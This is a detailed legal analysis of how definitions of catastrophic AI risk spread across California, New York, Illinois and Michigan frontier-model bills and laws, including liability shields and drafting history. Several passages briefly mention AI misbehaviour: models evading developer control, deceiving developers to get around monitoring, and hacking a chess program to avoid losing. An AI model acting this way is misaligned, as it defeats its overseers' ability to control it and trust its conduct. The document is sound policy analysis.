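# How catastrophe definitions built on mass-casualty weapons spread from California and New York to other states, Congress and other countries

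## The California and New York definitions

In 2025 California and New York each enacted a safety law for the most powerful AI models, usually called frontier models. As both laws now stand, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's first version also required that the computation cost more than $100 million. Each law defines one kind of disaster and bases most of the developer's duties on it. Under both definitions, an event counts as a disaster if it crosses a threshold of casualties or monetary damage and comes about in one of a few listed ways. Both lists begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Legislators in other states and in Congress have since reused this design, often word for word, and Illinois has made it law.

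Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Three months later she signed an amendment that replaced its definition with California's. The original New York definition still matters because other bills follow it.

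### California: catastrophic risk

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to an incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. The definition also lists three exclusions.

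The statute's definition requires both the threshold and a listed cause. A chemical weapon that could plausibly hurt only ten people falls short, however good the model's help. Bad medical advice that could kill sixty also falls short, because it is not a listed cause. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, gets this wrong by presenting the threshold and the causes as four parallel items joined by "or". On that reading, any expert help with a weapon would be catastrophic, whatever its likely toll.

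The definition covers risk, so it can be met before anyone is harmed, and the law's main duties concern that earlier stage. The risk must be "foreseeable", which excludes what nobody could have anticipated, and "material", which excludes the trivial. The act gives no probability for either term, so the developer has to judge.

The definition requires only a fairly loose causal link. A model can "materially contribute" to a mass killing without being its only or main cause, and there is no special rule for cases where a human does the killing. The definition also covers unreleased models, because it counts the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A model that runs only inside the company can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, as can one that thieves might copy from its servers.

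Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together toward the threshold of "more than 50", so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, though the act does not define a serious injury. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a separate section excludes "loss of value of equity", so an incident that only cut a company's market value by $1 billion would not qualify. The harm must come from a single incident, so 51 people harmed by a model one at a time, in unrelated conversations over a year, would not amount to a catastrophe. The act does not define "incident" either, so whether a months-long epidemic or a string of linked attacks would count as one is open to argument.

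The weapons clause, one of the listed causes, covers a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. It applies to cases where a human wrongdoer uses the model as an adviser. The act gives no test for "expert-level". The natural reading is help as good as a trained specialist could give, but the phrase could also mean help that a specialist would find useful, which is a higher bar.

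The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the reasons for the concern in its bill analysis of September 11, 2025, *SB 53* (2025). The analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used ordinary chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtain protocols for making them. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-design system for toxicity and had 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output" and above the computing threshold, and a specialised chemistry system like the one in the second example would normally meet neither condition.

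The clause on autonomous crime applies only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If a gang directs a ransomware attack on a hospital network and uses a model as its assistant throughout, the clause does not cover the attack, regardless of how many patients die. The weapons clause, however, does cover a gang that uses the same model to help make nerve gas. CBRN weapons are the only field in which the California wording counts a model's help to a human criminal as a cause in its own right.

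The remaining cause is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Such a loss of control counts if it could lead to casualties or damage above the threshold, even if it involves no weapon or crime.

Three exclusions follow, and the most important concerns public information. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The other source cannot itself be a foundation model (the statutory term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. In practice the exclusion mainly affects the weapons clause, where the model's contribution is usually information. A recipe that anyone can find in a library is excluded. Troubleshooting a failed synthesis, tailored to one person's equipment, is harder to find there and probably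 still counts, but the meaning of "substantially similar" is open to dispute.

The other exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The software exclusion adds little, because a catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution from the model.

### How California arrived at this wording

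The final text was settled late, and some bills elsewhere follow the earlier drafts. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) already includes the "foreseeable and material risk", but calls it "critical risk", sets the threshold at more than 100 people, and uses "result in" where the law now uses "materially contribute". By July the term was "catastrophic risk". The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), shows a threshold still at more than 100 people, harm arising from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" instead of the causes now listed in the law.

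That July list was wider. It included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not the model acted autonomously, so the ransomware gang above would have counted. It covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony" that a model committed with "limited human intervention", whereas the law now requires that there be no meaningful human involvement. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have allowed harms from a long campaign to be counted together.

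None of this remained by September. The committee's list of steps that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns includes folding the dangerous capabilities into the main definition and adding the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share value. The list omits the one change that widened the definition, which lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

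SB 53 contains the definition twice. The second copy, in the whistleblower protections, uses "foundation model" where the main text uses "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting dangers from the company's smaller models, below 10^26 operations, even though the publication duties do not cover those models.

### New York: critical harm

The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces a print in which the term covers two outcomes: 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or losses of at least $1 billion to "rights in money or property". A large developer must have "caused or materially enabled" the outcome by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The wording is derived from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Inside Global Tech, a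 legal blog, summarised that bill's "critical harms" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model, with CBRN weapons listed first among the ways such harm could occur.

New York's definition had two routes to critical harm. The first was "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. This clause did not mention help from the model or set a level for it; the link to the model came only from the words "caused or materially enabled" earlier in the sentence. The second was a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. California named four crimes, while New York included any offence in its penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such an offence. New York had no separate route for cyberattacks or for evading control.

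It also had no public-information exclusion and no single-incident rule, but it did have a test for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". Such harm counted against the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The test in the version introduced in March 2025, the New York Legislature's *A. 6453*, was much easier to satisfy. It required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

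This test would have mattered mostly for the weapons clause, because in nearly every weapons case a person stands between the developer and the harm. If a poisoner made a nerve agent with a model's expert help and killed 75 people, the deaths would exceed California's threshold but fall short of the 100 required by New York's original wording. If the poisoner killed 150 people, California's definition would still require only a foreseeable and material risk and a material contribution. New York's would have required proof that the poisoning was a foreseeable and *probable* consequence of, say, releasing the model. Releasing a widely used chatbot may make such a crime possible, but it would be hard to show that the crime was a probable consequence. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the RAISE test as the narrower standard.

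The original New York weapons clause covered more kinds of help than California's, but almost all of its requirements for connecting that help to the deaths were narrower. Neither text is stricter in every respect.

### New York switches to the California wording

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, Senate Bill 8828, appeared on January 8, 2026. *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), from the legislative tracker BillSponsor, records the Assembly's vote on March 11 and Hochul's signature on March 27. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The June 2025 text was due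 to take effect ninety days after becoming law, so it was in force for little more than a week at most before Hochul signed the amendment.

The amendment, the New York Legislature's *S. 8828* (2026), repealed the whole article and inserted a new one, with "catastrophic risk" in place of "critical harm". The new definition matches California's phrase for phrase: more than fifty people, a single incident, "expert-level assistance", the same four crimes and the same three exclusions. The differences are stylistic, such as numbers written as words and an "or" before the last item of a list. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* likewise finds that the two laws use the same definition.

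New York also borrowed from California's preamble. California's findings open with the claim that the state leads the world in AI, and they praise the technology's promise for "wildfire forecasting and prevention". New York's findings make the same claim about New York and keep the reference to wildfires. California's findings name "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as dangers, but the corresponding sentence in New York's findings mentions only "catastrophic risks".

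Adopting California's definition broadened New York's in some ways and narrowed it in others. It lowered the casualty threshold by about half, added evading control as a listed cause, and removed the "probable consequence" test. But help with a weapon must now be expert-level, publicly available information no longer counts, and the harm must come from a single incident. California's short list of crimes also replaced New York's broad catch-all of penal-law crimes.

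New York kept some of its own provisions outside the definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a law that replaced much of the original text but preserved several important provisions. The most visible of these is a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The biggest loss was the June 2025 act's ban on a large developer deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

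### What hangs on the definition

In both laws, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies must write about and partly determines what they must report. Neither law currently forbids developers from creating such a risk.

The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. For models it uses internally, it must send such summaries to a state office, by default every three months. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk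 from its models. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore limits what developers must disclose. For example, if a company finds that its model is very good at helping people run cyberattacks that they direct themselves, its framework may not have to address that finding.

Incident reporting covers more than catastrophes. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either leads to a single death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both states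 can let developers meet the reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June 2025 version of the bill.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is also hard to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to that of "catastrophic risk". Its list of causes stays the same unless legislators amend it.

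### Six questions for every later text

Small differences in wording show which text a bill's drafters worked from. SB 53 as enacted uses "more than 50" people, its drafts of spring and summer 2025 used "more than 100", and the RAISE Act uses "100 or more". SB 53 also uses "materially contribute", while the RAISE Act uses "caused or materially enabled", a phrase from SB 1047. The table compares the two source texts on six questions that bring out these differences.

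| Question | California wording (also New York's since 2026) | Original New York wording |
|---|---|---|
| What is the defined term? | Catastrophic risk, which can exist before any harm | Critical harm, meaning the harm itself |
| What are the thresholds? | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages; no single-incident rule |
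| What is the causal link? | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled", with a three-part test where a human inflicts the harm |
| What does the weapons clause require? | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon, with no level of help stated |
| What other causes count? | Autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Autonomous conduct amounting to any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
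| What is excluded? | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; other software's harm without material contribution; lost share value | No comparable list |

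## Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668: bills written before California's law was final

Legislators in Illinois and Michigan were already using a version of this definition while SB 53 was still changing, so it did not spread only from California's finished law. Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative, filed House Bill 3506 in Illinois on February 7, 2025. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced House Bill 4668 in Michigan on June 24, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Both bills define a "critical risk", the term SB 53 used that spring, and Michigan's definition nearly matches the one in Illinois's bill as amended in March. Neither bill has become law.

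### Illinois: from "non-trivial" to "material"

As filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* defined a critical risk as a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" that a developer's work on a foundation model "will result in" one of two outcomes. One was death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the other was more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come about through one of four causes:

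- the "creation and release" of a CBRN weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct by the model, with "limited human intervention", that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois weapons clause sets no minimum level of help, while California's requires "expert-level assistance". But the Illinois clause is narrower in another way, because it joins creation and release with "and" where California's law uses "or". If a group stole finished nerve agent from a military stockpile and used a model only to plan how to disperse it, California's clause would apply if the model's help was expert-level. On a strict reading, the Illinois clause would not apply, because nobody created a weapon during the attack.

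Harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. HB 3506 lacks California's public-information exclusion, but this test would rule out some of the same cases. A chatbot that repeats a poison recipe available in any library, for example, hardly makes a poisoning substantially easier. The two rules can lead to different results when a model finds in seconds a public document that an attacker would have needed weeks to find. HB 3506 could count the resulting harm because the model made the attack easier, even though the information was public.

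Didech replaced the bill's whole text on March 18. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) changed "non-trivial" to "material", which probably raised the threshold for risk. A non-trivial risk is anything more than negligible, while lawyers usually call something material when it is significant enough to affect a decision. The amendment also required the harm to come through "an incident", a word missing from the filed version, and limited the cyberattack clause to attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A ransomware attack that people direct with a model's help could therefore count under the Illinois wording but not under California's.

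The amendment dropped loss of control from the list of causes. Developers would still have had to explain how their tests allow for a model that "could evade the control" of its developer or user, but an escape would have counted only if it led to one of the remaining causes. The change may matter little in practice, because a runaway model that harmed more than 100 people would most likely do so through a cyberattack or through conduct that would be a crime in a human. The definition would not have covered a disaster that involved neither, such as an accident caused by conduct that would be careless but not grossly negligent in a human.

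Business groups opposed the bill, though apparently not because of its definition. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce called it "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective" and warned about trade secrets. Miller (2025), in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor*, reported that the House cybersecurity committee approved the amended bill by 7 votes to 4 on March 20, after Didech agreed to keep working on amendments. Didech's next amendment, also titled *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), came on April 8 and left the definition of critical risk unchanged. It would have required developers to publish reports every 180 days instead of every 90, and let them hold auditors' findings for the attorney general instead of publishing them.

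The House never voted on that version. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025), the bill went back to the Rules Committee on April 11, 2025, and the only later entry is a new co-sponsor in January 2026. By then other bills were moving ahead of it. Capitol News Illinois names Didech as the House sponsor of SB 315. Illinois enacted that bill in 2026 with definitions that closely track California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

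### Michigan's definition

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) repeats most of the Illinois definition as it stood after the March amendment, including the "foreseeable and material risk", the casualty threshold of more than 100 people, the "creation and release" of a CBRN weapon, and the cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model. As in Illinois, loss of control is not listed as a cause and appears only among the things a developer's tests must take into account. Michigan's clause on autonomous crime is slightly wider because it covers any crime with the required mental state, while the Illinois clause is limited to offenses in the state's criminal code.

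The Michigan bill sets the damage threshold at more than $1 billion, but some published accounts give lower figures. Gander Newsroom, a Michigan news outlet, and the article *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) both put it at $100 million. They may have confused it with the $100 million spending test that decides which companies the bill covers. The House Fiscal Agency's nonpartisan analysis for legislators, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), gives "$1.0 million", presumably a slip for billion. With a threshold of $1 million, one ordinary ransomware attack on a mid-sized company could qualify as a critical risk.

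The Illinois bill put the rule about intervening human actors outside the list of causes, where it limited all of them. Michigan's drafters, who may have done so by accident, made the rule a fourth item on the list, alongside the weapon, the cyberattack and the autonomous crime. A court would probably still give it the Illinois meaning, because its words "only if" make sense only as a limit on the other items. But it could be read literally as having no effect, since the bill requires only an incident "of any of the following kinds" and a weapons attack already satisfies the first item.

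On that reading, Michigan's test is much easier to meet than the "probable consequence" test that New York's legislature had passed about two weeks earlier. Like HB 3506, the Michigan bill has no exclusions for public information, federal activity or lost share value.

As in California, the definition determines what developers must write about. It also determines when the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, which is when a developer's activities "present an imminent critical risk". The bill has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, and this power is the closest it comes to one.

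### Where the wording came from

The earliest firmly dated text with the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is the copy of California's SB 53 that the AGORA database collected on March 5, 2025. That was thirteen days before Didech's amendment and almost four months before Lightner's bill. AGORA dates SB 53's introduction to January 7, so California's definition could be older or younger than the one Didech filed on February 7.

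HB 4668 also requires a published safety protocol, reports every 90 days and a yearly outside audit, as the Illinois bill did. In both bills, each report covers the period from 120 to 30 days before it appears. Michigan's drafters did not get these requirements from SB 53, which in March dealt only with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection. The four definitions in the table have the same weapons clause and the same casualty and damage thresholds.

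| | Illinois HB 3506 as filed, February 7 | California SB 53, copy of March 5 | Illinois HB 3506 as amended, March 18 | Michigan HB 4668, June 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Foreseeable and non-trivial | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and material |
| Cyberattacks covered | Any | Any | Conducted or assisted by a model | Conducted or assisted by a model |
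| Loss of control as a cause | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test for an intervening person | Substantially easier or more likely | None | Substantially easier or more likely | Same words, moved into the list of causes |
| Developers covered | $100 million of computing on one model | $100 million of computing on one model | $5 million on one model and $100 million in 12 months | $5 million on one model and $100 million in 12 months |

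Michigan's bill follows the March version of the Illinois text, not the April one. It keeps the 90-day reports and the publication of audits, both of which Didech had by then offered to drop. It also lacks "customer or employee privacy", a ground for redacting documents that he added in April. Lightner's drafters therefore probably worked from the March amendment or from an almost identical draft circulating separately.

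The link between Illinois and California is harder to establish. Both early texts' definitions of "employee" mention advisers who work on "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", but neither bill defines a critical harm or a covered model. Those terms come from California's vetoed SB 1047. This shared mistake alone shows only that both drafters borrowed from that bill. But SB 1047 set its damage figure at $500 million, while the two 2025 texts share a new figure of $1 billion, the same four causes in the same order, the same three-part definition of a foundation model and the same spending test. Either one drafter copied the other, or both worked from the same newer draft.

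New York's bill, which its sponsors introduced on March 5, contains parts of the same text, arranged differently. The New York State Senate's print has "limited human intervention", the same description of crimes and the same test for an intervening person, which Illinois had published a month earlier. The two spending figures, $5 million on a single model and $100 million overall, appeared first in New York and less than two weeks later in Illinois. A Colorado bill from the same session also based its coverage on the cost of training a foundation model. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2025) measures that cost by "the average cost of an equivalent amount" of computing, and Didech's March amendment uses the same words.

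So much exchange of wording in both directions within a few weeks is more easily explained by a shared draft, or by sponsors trading drafts, than by each state copying the last one to publish. But none of the bills identifies such a source, and the public record does not show whether Illinois took the word "material" from California or both took it from the same drafter. California's enacted law cannot have been the source. Nor was SB 53 the first of these bills to attach the definition to publication duties. Didech's bill did that in February, while Senator Scott Wiener proposed such duties for SB 53 only in July, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, a comparison from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

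Later commentary tends to overlook this order of events. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists HB 4668 with the California and New York laws and later bills in Illinois and Massachusetts as measures that "share core priorities". Their duties are similar, since all of them make developers publish safety plans, but their definitions are less alike. The Michigan bill keeps the definition from a spring 2025 draft, which has a higher casualty threshold and wider cyberattack coverage than California's law and none of its exclusions.

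### The Michigan hearing and the bill's critics

Lightner chairs the Michigan House Judiciary Committee, which heard testimony in the summer of 2025 on HB 4668 and its companion, HB 4667, her bill to create new felonies for criminal uses of AI. The fullest account is *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI As Its Creators Struggle To Control It?* by MIRS, a news service that covers Michigan's state government. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, and Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment spoke for the bills. The witnesses told the committee that AI was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Kroth added that people could misuse AI to identify dangerous substances, and described models that hacked a chess program to avoid losing.

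The members' questions were mostly about enforcement. Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be responsible if a system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime, and Kroth answered that the company "can be held accountable". HB 4668 only partly supports that answer. It would fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to publish its protocol, follow it or have it audited, but it would create no new liability for the crime itself. MIRS also joined the two spending tests with "or", which would cover any company that had ever spent $5 million on one model. The bill requires both, so it would cover only developers that spent at least $100 million on computing in the previous year.

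The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, objected that the bills would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies". It also warned that businesses sorting customer data in a spreadsheet could face prison. That warning applies to HB 4667, which defines AI extremely broadly, but not to HB 4668, which covers only developers with computing budgets of at least $100 million.

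The Mackinac Center's prediction about relocation covers both bills but fits HB 4668 poorly. Under that bill's text, a developer could not escape the duties by leaving Michigan, because the definition of a large developer does not mention where the company is based. Courts might still limit how far the state can apply the law beyond its borders, and a company could decide that a state with such a law is a bad place to invest. The Mackinac Center gives no example of a developer that planned to leave. It also expects class actions over breaches of HB 4668, but the bill leaves enforcement of the safety duties to the attorney general and lets only employees who suffer retaliation sue for themselves.

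The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, which the Mackinac Center quotes, had a stronger objection. It called the requirements "overly burdensome and impractical" and argued that Congress should legislate so that companies would not face conflicting state rules. Doris had answered much the same point at the hearing, when Kelly Breen, a Democrat, asked about conflicts with federal law. He said his group would support the same bill at the federal level, but that Congress was slow and many of the risks were already present. The Chamber's worry has some basis in the texts. By the end of June, Illinois, Michigan, New York and California had four related but different definitions, and a developer covered by all of them would have had to assess its models against each.

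Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) noted that the bill had support from both parties but expected it to stall, and it did. On September 10 the Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 0, with members of both parties in favor, to send it to the Committee on Communications and Technology. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) shows that the Judiciary Committee did so without recommending that the bill pass, though it recommended passage of another bill it reported that day.

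A week later the House moved HB 4668 to the Committee on Regulatory Reform, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). On March 19, 2026, it sent the bill back to Communications and Technology, the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025). The bill will lapse at the end of the 2025–2026 session unless both chambers pass it first.

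## Illinois SB 3444: the definition used to limit liability

While HB 3506 waited in the House Rules Committee, another Illinois Democrat, Senator Bill Cunningham of Chicago, filed Senate Bill 3444 on February 4, 2026. Its definition of "critical harm" is nearly the same as New York's original one. New York's legislature had used the term for harms that developers must guard against, but SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for critical harms if they had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

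Because SB 3444 uses the definition of "critical harm" to limit liability, widening it takes legal claims away from more victims, whereas widening it in the RAISE Act gave developers more to guard against.

### Changes to the New York definition

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois SB 3444) keeps New York's thresholds for critical harm, which are 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damages. It also keeps New York's causal link ("caused or materially enabled") and copies its weapons clause word for word. As in New York, the only other way to meet the definition is for a model to commit a crime autonomously. The drafters changed several other details, and most of the changes expand the protection from liability.

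| | Original New York wording | SB 3444 | Effect on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm inflicted by another person | Counts only if it passes a three-part test | No test | Wider |
| Autonomous crimes | Penal-law crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any criminal offense of intent, recklessness or negligence | Wider |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing, or a costly model distilled from one | More than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing | Mostly wider |
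| Developers covered | Those that have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, except universities doing academic research | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, one frontier model | Wider |
| Financial damage | To "rights in money or property" | To "rights in property" | Possibly narrower |

The omission of New York's test for harm caused by another person matters most in weapons cases. That test would have limited the Illinois liability shield to foreseeable and preventable attacks, where victims have the best claims. Without it, the shield also covers unforeseeable attacks, though this may make little practical difference because victims of those attacks would struggle to win a negligence suit anyway.

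The act New York's legislature passed in June 2025, as AGORA reproduces it, gave victims no new right to sue, but it stated that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". SB 3444 has no such clause, because its main effect is to limit those remedies.

### How the shield works

A court applying SB 3444 would first decide whether the harm met the bill's definition of a critical harm. If it did not, the liability shield would not apply and the case would proceed under ordinary law.

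If it was a critical harm, the court would then decide whether the developer caused it "intentionally or recklessly". If so, the developer would lose its protection from liability. The bill does not define recklessness, but lawyers generally use the word for consciously disregarding a serious risk. A developer that was merely negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, would keep its protection.

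The court would then check whether the developer had published a "safety and security protocol" before releasing the model, and had followed it. The protocol summarises how the company tests for critical harm, what results would lead it to act, what precautions it takes and how it protects unreleased model weights, among other things. When it releases the model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its test results and what it did about any risks it found. It can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

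These conditions set no minimum level of safety. The RAISE Act's protocol had to describe "reasonable protections" that, if carried out, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm." SB 3444 requires only a description of whatever the developer does. A company that used no outside assessors could say so and still qualify, because the protocol need only cover "whether and how" it uses them. The developer also needs to have followed the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol has to explain how the company will monitor a deployed model, but a company that abandoned the monitoring a month after release would apparently still meet this condition. Victims could still try to argue that abandoning it was reckless.

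There were easier ways to qualify. A new model would need no new documents if its developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol would also qualify if it did either of two things:

- agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, the article on codes of practice;
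- signed an agreement that let a US federal agency test its frontier models and publish information about its evaluations of released ones.

Such a developer "shall be deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection. Since the subsection also contains the rule about intent and recklessness, a literal reading could protect even a reckless developer from liability. A court would probably apply the phrase only to the documents.

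Companies could also have qualified for the liability shield by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The largest companies have had to publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53 since January 2026, so if a court found the two schemes similar enough, they would have gained protection in Illinois without writing any new documents.

Under the bill, publishing the protocol and report is optional, as are following the European rules and reaching an agreement with a federal agency. A developer that published nothing would break no rule but would have to defend itself under ordinary law. Some press accounts describe these options as requirements. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, wrote that the bill would require companies either to follow the European rules or to reach an agreement with a federal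 agency. Filing a false certificate about a federal agreement would be a violation, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

The whole act, including the liability shield, would stop applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. The bill does not address what would then happen to lawsuits over earlier disasters.

### An attack with 99 victims, and one with 100

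Suppose someone makes a CBRN weapon with material help from a frontier model and then releases it in a public place. The developer had published its documents and was not reckless, but it had carelessly missed a gap in its safeguards that reasonable testing would have found. Property damage is well below $1 billion.

If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people, it does not count as a critical harm, and the shield does not apply. Legal Examiner notes that people in Illinois harmed by AI may still be able to bring traditional negligence and product liability claims. *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl* (Pensyl, 2026), a statement to Cunningham's subcommittee for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, explains how these claims differ. Negligence is based on a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Under product liability, a manufacturer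 can have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The 99 victims could argue their case, and the missed gap would be good evidence of negligence, but they could still lose, for example if a court held that the attacker alone was responsible.

If a 100th person suffers a serious injury, the attack becomes a critical harm. The developer was no more careless, but it now has a complete defense against all 100 victims, including the 99 who could otherwise have sued it for negligence.

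SB 3444 would therefore have protected developers from negligence and product liability claims over the largest harms while leaving them exposed to the same claims over smaller ones. The bill has no provision on harm below the threshold, so it does not treat a published protocol as evidence of reasonable care in those cases. Above the threshold, it removes liability rather than capping it, and it sets up no insurance or compensation fund for victims.

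The threshold would also have given developers a strange incentive to show in court that at least 100 people were seriously injured, and victims an incentive to show that the number was lower. The bill does not define a serious injury, and it has no rule for a victim whose injuries become serious after the trial has started. It also lacks California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so a developer whose model had helped with three separate attacks, each with 40 victims, could argue that together they were one critical harm.

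To use the shield, a developer would also have to accept that its model "caused or materially enabled" the disaster, which defendants normally deny. This would probably deter few developers, because a defendant can argue that its model did not contribute to the disaster and that, if it did, the shield applies.

Read literally, the definition may also leave minor injuries outside the liability shield, because critical harm means "the death or serious injury" of the victims. Someone who spent a night in hospital after an attack could perhaps sue when the families of people killed in it could not.

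SB 3444 would still have left developers exposed to some very large claims. As under the California wording, its definition would not cover a cyberattack that a gang directed with a model's help, however many people died, and it normally would not cover disastrous medical advice. The bill protects a developer whose model helped a human attacker only where CBRN weapons are involved. The protection also applies only to developers, so a company that built a product on someone else's model would still face ordinary liability.

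### OpenAI's support and the bill's critics

Cutinello described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when Cunningham presented it to the Senate's AI and Social Media Subcommittee on April 9, 2026. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post by nomadsvagabonds, OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom in August 2025 to propose that developers who complied with federal and international frameworks should get a "safe harbor" from California's rules. The European and federal routes in SB 3444 follow the same idea but go further, because they offer a safe harbor from lawsuits by victims rather than from a state's regulations.

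OpenAI defended the bill that April as a way to reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic, its main rival, opposed it and backed a competing bill on safety plans and incident reporting. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quoted Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state government relations, calling SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's reach, since developers would still have been liable for recklessness and for smaller harms.

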